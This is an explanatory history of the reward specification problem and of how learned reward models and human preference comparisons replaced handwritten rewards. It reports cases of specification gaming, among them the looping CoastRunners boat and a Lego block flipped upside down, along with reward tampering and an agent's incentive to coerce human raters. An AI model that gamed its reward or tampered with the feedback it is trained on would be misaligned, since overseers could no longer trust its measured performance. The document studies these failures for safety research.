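# How learned reward models changed the reward specification problem, 2016 to 2023

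## What a reward function is and why writing one is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to get more reward in future. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and until about 2016 a human designer usually wrote it by hand. Between 2017 and 2023, the leading AI laboratories began to replace the handwritten rule with scores from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements of behaviour. They did this first for simulated robots and games, and later for language models. Much of the earlier literature on AI safety dealt with how handwritten reward functions go wrong, so it was unclear how much of that literature still applied after the change.

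### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a learning system, called the agent, acts in an environment. At each time step it takes an action, the state of the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. This loop runs until some end condition is met or continues indefinitely. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which assigns each state either a single action (a deterministic policy) or probabilities over the possible actions (a stochastic policy). In current systems the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's parameters. *AI Safety 101*, an online textbook with a chapter on reward misspecification, contrasts this with supervised learning, where people supply a correct answer for every input. In reinforcement learning the designer specifies only what to achieve, and the agent works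 out how by experiment.

Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose the designer gives 10 points when the box arrives, subtracts 1 point per step, and does not discount later rewards. The straight route takes 4 steps and knocks over the vase, for a total of 6 points. The route around the vase takes 6 steps, for a total of 4. Early in training, the robot moves largely at random and finds both routes. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to the higher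 total more likely, and after enough attempts the robot knocks over the vase every time. The algorithm is working correctly, but the reward function doesn't include the vase, so the robot loses no points for knocking it over.

The designer can take away 5 points for a broken vase, which lowers the straight route's score to 1 and makes the robot go around. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could disrupt the room in many other ways, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise them all. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major damage there for a tiny gain on the aspect that counts.

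An optimiser ranks candidate behaviours by their score and has no access to the designer's reasons for the scoring. If a behaviour the designer never thought of scores higher than the intended one, a good enough search will find it. *AI Safety 101* notes that in some cases a moderate increase in optimisation power drastically increases such exploits. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one with the same reward function will behave well.

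Designers may also reward something other than what they want because rewards for the task itself are often too rare to learn from. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must carry out a long sequence of specific actions to reach a key. Random play almost never gets there, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Designers usually address this with reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards for progress. These speed up learning, but the agent may collect them at the expense of the task.

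### Proxies, Goodhart's law and two kinds of alignment

The specification problem is the difficulty of giving a system an objective that leads it to do what its designers intend. A robot that meets its objective but floods the floor is a small example. Most objectives that designers can write down are proxies, measurable substitutes for what they want, as an exam mark is for understanding.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The stock illustration is a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made masses of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to total weight, and it produced large lumps of steel. Number and weight had both been reasonable measures while nobody was trying to maximise them. A proxy correlates with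 a goal across ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy selects for unusual behaviour, where the correlation may not hold.

Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what the designers want, which is where the nail planners failed. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues the training objective. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching the exit may learn to walk towards green lamps if one hangs over the exit in every training building. It will then fail in the first building where the lamp is elsewhere, even though the reward function was correct. Replacing a handwritten reward function with a learned one changes the training objective, so it directly affects outer alignment and affects inner alignment only indirectly, if at all.

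The division is imperfect because an agent can collect reward through a bug in the software that runs the reward function, even when the function itself is correct.

### Wishes that do not fit in a formula

An older argument than the vase example holds that even a patient designer could not finish the list of things to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes any outcome its user specifies more probable. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not accept instructions in English, so the user rates outcomes by how far the mother's body is from the centre of the building, with further being better. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey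 window and breaks her neck.

Yudkowsky argues that people do not even consider plans they would find horrifying, so a request looks much safer to the person making it than it is. Each patch adds a judgement about only one more path, and the number of paths has no practical limit. The wish also leaves out much of what the user wants. The user wants the mother alive, uninjured and not traumatised, and would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that human judgement must have a finite description, since the brain is finite, but that description could still be very long.

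Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that leaving out a single component of human values can lose almost everything. For example, a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. This claim is stronger and harder to accept than the claim that human values are complex. If they were only complex, a description that captured nearly all of them might produce a future nearly as good as the best one. Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion in the post, and writes that its defence rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

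In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers rather than in other human words. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom's verdict that explicitly coding a complete representation of human goals appears "hopelessly out of reach". Petersen is more optimistic than Bostrom about how a superintelligence would behave, but he thinks even trivial goals are hard to specify this way. A programmer who wants a machine to maximise paperclips must specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper.

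Bostrom states the resulting dilemma in another 2014 paper, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. A goal such as calculating digits of π is fairly easy to program but unlikely to be safe. A goal such as carrying out what humanity would want if it reflected more fully may well lead to a good outcome, but nobody knows how to code it.

*Superintelligence 20*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who called this view a serious flaw. Davis observes that Bostrom cites the difficulty of computer vision to support his case, yet assumes that AI researchers will solve computer vision. Davis considers understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems in AI, and argues that any machine capable of manipulating people would have to solve it anyway. He proposes choosing a set of admirable dead people and telling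 such a machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

The crux is whether a machine that understands human morality would be motivated to follow it. Davis finds it hard to see what would stop it from doing so. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that his argument concerned the complexity of what a superintelligence's makers would have to get it to value, never what it could understand or predict. On that reading, Davis's proposal removes the long list but still needs a way to base the training reward on the machine's understanding of "disapproved".

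The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different objection, from metaethics. He has argued that the complexity thesis is closely tied to anti-realism, the minority view among philosophers that there are no objective moral facts. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling such questions. The objection matters little in practice for someone designing a reward function, because even if morality does have a short formula, nobody has found it.

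In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid writing the formula. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and the result would be built into more intelligent machines as their source of reinforcement. This design is structurally close to a modern reward model. Yudkowsky criticised it in *Magical Categories* (2008), and Petersen quotes his later description of where the goal of maximising smiles could lead, a region of space tiled with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". The idea of a learned reward therefore predates the laboratories' use of it, as does the suspicion that a powerful optimiser would exploit the learned recogniser just as it exploits a written rule.

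### Inferring the reward from behaviour

The main alternative to writing a reward function by hand was to infer one from demonstrations. People who cannot write down what good driving consists of can still drive well, and a machine might work out the reward function from how they drive. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is optimal and looks for the reward function behind it. Economists similarly infer preferences from choices, but as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, they typically study single decisions rather than the long sequences that inverse reinforcement learning deals with.

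Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy copied from a driver covers the situations in the demonstrations, but a machine with the right reward function can work out what to do in new ones.

For an environment with a finite number of states, Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions fit an observed policy. Call the action that the expert takes in each state $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for all the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one state to another. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

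$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state for someone who keeps acting as the expert does. The whole condition therefore means that, from every state, the expert's action leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

Too many reward functions pass this test, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy optimal. Someone who carries a box around a vase may care about the vase or may be avoiding a wet patch on the floor, and one walk across the room isn't enough to tell which. Among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell favored those under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin and the rewards are small and mostly zero. These heuristics make the calculation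 tractable but don't guarantee that the chosen function reflects what the expert cared about. Pieter Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), aimed only to match the expert's performance, without necessarily recovering the expert's true reward function. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) still present degeneracy as the fundamental limitation of inverse reinforcement learning.

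Human experts make mistakes, and an algorithm that assumes every action is optimal will treat those mistakes as preferences. Ng and Russell identified this as an important problem for later work.

The limit of demonstrations that matters most for this history is that somebody has to be able to perform the task. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated body in a physics program. Anyone can see whether it is running properly, but specifying the right sequence of commands to its joints is almost impossible for a person. A backflip is also easy to recognise, but it is hard to write a reward function for one or to demonstrate one through a robot's motors. If recognition is enough, a person only has to judge what the machine does, and a classifier trained on those judgements can supply the reward.

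A learned classifier, like a hand-written rule, can give full reward when the task has not been done. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a trained classifier as its reward function. The classifier's estimated probability of success rose to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The learning algorithm had found an unusual arm movement that the classifier scored as a success because the classifier's training data contained no failures of that kind.

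Laboratories nevertheless relied on people's ability to recognise good behaviour, mostly by asking them which of two behaviours they preferred. The earlier worries had all been about written objectives: no list covers every side effect, proxies fail when optimised hard, and some values are too intricate to code. Did learned reward models ease each of these worries, shift it into the human feedback, or leave it untouched?

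## The 2016 agenda and the boat that would not finish the race

Most of the 2016 worries come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that contains the box and the vase. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released it in June 2016. Amodei and colleagues looked for problems that researchers could already study by experiment. Public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and prone to imprecise speculation. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected.

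They sorted accidents by where in the design process the mistake occurs, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

A designer may write down the wrong objective, and then even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. Side effects such as the broken vase come from this mistake, and so does reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes may disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

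A designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but nobody will answer such questions all day. Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system well with so few checks.

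Finally, learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. For example, a robot that has never encountered a pet may try to wash one with soap. Distributional shift also affects the objective once a trained network supplies the reward. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks that depend on trained systems may fail silently on unfamiliar inputs, and a reward model depends on its training data in the same way.

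The list became a common reference point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the list's problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### Six causes of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond the carelessness of individual designers, and they listed six.

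"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists partially observed goals as the first source of reward hacking. The designer of a cleaning robot cares about the state of the office, but the robot has only an imperfect view of part of it. If the reward depends on how few messes the robot sees, it can get the full reward by closing its eyes. There is always a reward function over the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated for anyone to use.

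Complicated systems give an agent more to exploit, because larger programs have more bugs and an agent with many available strategies is more likely to find one that triggers a bug affecting its reward. For example, an agent playing *Super Mario* could in principle execute arbitrary code from within the game.

The entry on abstract rewards bears most directly on what the laboratories did next. A sophisticated reward has to refer to concepts such as "clean", and a neural network may have to learn them. Researchers already knew that they could fool such networks with adversarial examples, inputs altered so that the network misjudges them. Amodei and colleagues added that a learned reward function with many input dimensions may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, and training covers very few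 of the possible combinations. The network may give an enormous score to an image outside its training that no person would call a clean room. Amodei and colleagues thus listed learned rewards as a cause of reward hacking a year before the first deep preference-learning system, which Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano helped to build.

Goodhart's law is the fourth cause. A cleaning robot's success may ordinarily be proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Feedback loops are a special case in which the measure amplifies itself. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts are useful.

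The last cause is environmental embedding. A physical device has to compute the reward, although textbooks treat it as something the environment provides, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that device. For example, a program that plays a board game could alter the sensor that counts the score. Researchers often called this wireheading, and later work classed it as reward tampering. Human feedback removes the need to write the reward rule down, but it also makes people part of the system that computes the reward. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about this arrangement because it gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm those people to get reward, and they thought this form of hacking especially hard to avoid.

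"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several tentative defences. Capping the reward rules out rare, enormous payoffs but doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Combining several reward functions makes hacking harder unless one bad behaviour scores well on all of them. Designers could plant deliberate vulnerabilities and monitor them as trip wires, though a capable enough agent might recognise and avoid them. They could also train a reward function on data in advance and then freeze it so that the agent can't influence it. But a frozen reward function can't learn from anything the agent does later, which may open new vulnerabilities.

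### Predicting a reward that people rarely give

The pages on scalable oversight contain an early sketch of a reward model. The designer of the cleaning robot wants to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend that long on every training episode, so training has to use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The gap between these signals and the full inspection makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because the inspection might have caught both.

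Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. They first suggested training a model to predict the reward from the state and using its predictions in episodes where the reward is not shown, with an allowance for their lower confidence. They cited earlier work that tried a version of this with direct human feedback. Many existing algorithms already fitted similar predictors for other purposes, so they thought the approach might be "eminently feasible". In a variant, the agent chooses which moments to have judged. A system learning an Atari game could request the number of points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and work out the scoring from a handful of answers. They proposed starting with simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, with rewards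 in a random 10 percent of episodes, then moving on to Atari games and later to robot locomotion with rewards given directly by a person.

They also expected rare but reliable judgements to discourage concealment. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the final verdict, so the robot gains nothing by hiding the mess. This argument holds only if the inspector looks under the rug. The scheme addresses judgements that are hard to obtain, and it assumes that they are correct.

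### CoastRunners and the collections of loopholes

The agenda's best-known illustration came in December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives no points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

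The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent was better than people at boat racing, and would have had to watch it play to see that it wasn't.

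Clark and Amodei named three remedies besides more careful design. An agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. People could also judge whole episodes or share control with the agent, and Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward in which finishing matters.

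All three replace the written score with something learned from people or from other tasks, and the post warns that this may fail too. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher. If a neural network extrapolates the reward, adversarial examples could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't correspond to any sensible goal. This was the second time in six months that Amodei had co-written this warning.

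*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, turned the boat's fault into a repeatable test. It used small worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares, each with a visible reward function and a hidden performance function that measures what the designer wants. In its boat race, the agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction, while the hidden function counts progress around the track. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as many points as completing laps. In another world, the agent gets points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes them all look watered. In both worlds, and in a third where the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner, two standard algorithms, each trained for a million steps, earned high reward but scored badly on the hidden function.

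Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward. They noted that an agent that copes badly with new conditions loses reward, so training pushes it to improve. When the reward function is faulty, training provides no such push, because the fault doesn't reduce the agent's reward. They therefore suggested that specification problems deserved higher priority.

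*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, April 2020) draws on a collection of around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited an error in the simulated physics, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The collection includes only cases that people noticed and sent in, so we can't tell from it how often training goes wrong, but the fault appears across many unrelated tasks. The post puts such tricks on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. Both were solutions the designers hadn't foreseen, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective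 way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. They call the problem "far from solved", with or without learned rewards.

### Penalties for changing the world

Some researchers kept the written reward and added a general penalty for side effects, so that a designer would only have to describe the task.

Amodei and colleagues had sketched several such penalties, along with their flaws. Penalising any difference from the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing seems better, but suddenly doing nothing is unsafe for a robot carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the agent's potential influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. That measure counts control of a button that cuts the power to a million houses as only one bit,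 and penalising it might lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave these ideas a common form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the written reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, but not the reward for an omelette, which requires broken eggs.

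For $d$ they proposed relative reachability:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $R(x; s)$ is high if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$ quickly and zero if it can't get there. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach. Older methods measured only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred.

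The baseline proved harder to choose. The DeepMind team tested the options in toy worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In the other, the agent earns reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the rescue. The team called this offsetting. To avoid it, they compared each state with what would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and added a forecast to catch delayed effects. They didn't claim that this was a complete solution.

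Two years later, much the same group described a flaw in that baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In one example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, even if it then closes it, and from then on a broken vase counts as the default outcome. So it has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning, the baseline that had led to offsetting. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own actions, but closing the door prevents damage, while putting the vase back defeats the task. A formula that measures only distance from inaction can't distinguish between them without some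 information about what people want.

The 2020 method defines side effects as lost opportunities to complete future tasks. It gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and uses a baseline to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Toy world | Written reward only | Bonus for reversibility | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, approximated by a network |
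|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact method works perfectly until the world becomes slightly larger, and the version that can grow makes mistakes.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took a related penalty to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. Their agent received

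$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q$ estimates how well the agent could do on an unrelated, automatically generated goal, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An action therefore costs reward if it changes what the agent could achieve elsewhere. Surprisingly, one such goal was enough. On the task with the most random change, the agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an ordinary agent with 39 percent of the side effects. On another task the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third the agent earned less reward than it would have without the penalty. When Turner and colleagues raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They ran the main comparison in the same environments they had used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. It was a real advance on toy worlds with a few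 dozen states, but still a long way from an office.

### The written reward as evidence

The other attempt to keep the written reward changed how the agent interprets it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a mobile robot that should reach its target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none in her tests. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so her reward function contains no information about her preferences regarding lava. The robot should therefore treat the function as an observation about what she wants, made in a particular setting.

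Suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(\xi)$ of a route $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she meant, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big).$$

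The more a designer would really value the behaviour that a reward leads to in training, the more likely she is to write that reward, and $\beta$ expresses how competent she is. Bayes' rule then converts the reward she wrote into probabilities for the rewards she may have meant. The robot samples some of these candidates and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Some candidates penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

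Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps with 5 percent lava after training on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot avoided the lava far more often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings per square. In a test of reward hacking, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, and the robot went to the target that both sensors detected. All methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because such a classifier can label lava as the target.

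Inverse reward design has to solve a planning problem explicitly, which limits it to small environments, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the designer's reward must lead to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment. The CoastRunners score did not meet that condition, because it produced the wrong behaviour in the game OpenAI had chosen it for. Inverse reward design therefore helps mainly when a reward that worked in training is used in a new situation.

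Both approaches try to guess what the designer left out, but a person watching the agent could supply it directly. Leike and colleagues reasoned that if a trained predictor came to match their hidden performance function, "the specification problem would disappear", although an agent could still exploit a slightly wrong predictor where feedback was scarce. Krakovna and colleagues were more doubtful that human oversight would teach an agent to avoid side effects. The agent would learn only about the settings in which it was overseen, and they thought it unclear how well it would generalise to others. They expected a built-in penalty for side effects to be more reliable, and suggested using one as the starting point for a learned reward.

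## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips, 2017

In June 2017, six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which replaced the written reward with human judgements on tasks as hard as Atari games. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. The agent never received the game score or any other written reward. The experiments put into practice the reward model sketched in the 2016 agenda, on much the same kinds of task the agenda had proposed.

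A person can't practically replace the reward function, because these agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model trained on a few hours of human judgement can score all of that experience. People saw less than 1 percent of what the agents did, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a figure of about 0.1 percent.

### Earlier work with preferences

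Researchers had been training agents on human rankings for several years. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field in 46 pages.

Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour's group. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where an engineer may know what the whole swarm should do but be unable to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its part. The engineer can still say which of two attempts looked better. In their method, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and chooses a new behaviour to try. The estimate scored each attempt with a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in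 different sensor-and-motor states. A couple of dozen rankings produced a competent policy on two small test problems, including driving a car up a hill.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked an expert to compare short snippets instead of whole attempts. They allowed for errors in the expert's answers, and one of their two methods for choosing questions looked for cases where candidate policies disagreed. The 2017 method also uses all three ideas. But their expert was a program that already knew the target policy, so they did not test how real people would answer.

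The 2017 work was new mainly in scale. Akrour's group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom or with small discrete worlds, and described behaviour using features chosen in advance. Christiano and colleagues used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and let a neural network learn from raw game images. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but because the clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

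### Three processes running at once

The method keeps two kinds of neural network, a policy and a reward model, which the paper calls a reward predictor. Three processes run side by side, and none of them waits for the others:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from this behaviour and sends them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
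3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains, so the team chose learning algorithms that can handle such changes. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread.

The system used an ensemble of three reward models. Each was trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy received the average of their rescaled outputs as its reward. The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A comparison would probably do little to improve the models if they already agreed on the pair. Christiano and colleagues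 call this method a crude approximation to choosing the most informative question, and they found that on some tasks it performed worse than random choice.

Requests for comparisons were most frequent at the start of training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of requests then fell to half its initial value after 2 million time steps and a quarter after 6 million. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for behaviour it had not yet discovered. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old ones would not outweigh new ones.

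The team also had to remove clues that gave away the reward. An Atari screen displays the score, and a network could trivially work out the reward from it, so they covered the score with a black rectangle. A robot simulation normally ends when the robot falls over, which also gives the agent information about the task. They removed such endings, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling is bad.

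### From choices to scores

Raters give choices, whereas reinforcement learning needs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It gives each option a positive strength $s$ and assumes that people choose option 1 over option 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}.$$

An option three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Rewards, unlike strengths, can be negative, and they add up over the steps of a clip. Taking the exponential of the total turns any sum into a positive strength. Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward the model predicts for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these predictions over the two clips. Setting $s = e^{R}$ gives

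$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about a 73 percent chance that a rater prefers the first clip. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons therefore can't fix a zero point for the reward, and the team had to set one by rescaling. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other.

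To fit the model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the rater preferred the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. In the example, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater prefers the first clip and 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. That probability is 0.27 after the expected choice, which moves the scores slightly further apart, and 0.73 after the surprising one, which moves them closer together. Over thousands of pairs, training settles on scores that reproduce the raters' choices as well as the network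 can.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. The plain formula can't accommodate this, since its probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random:

$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71.$$

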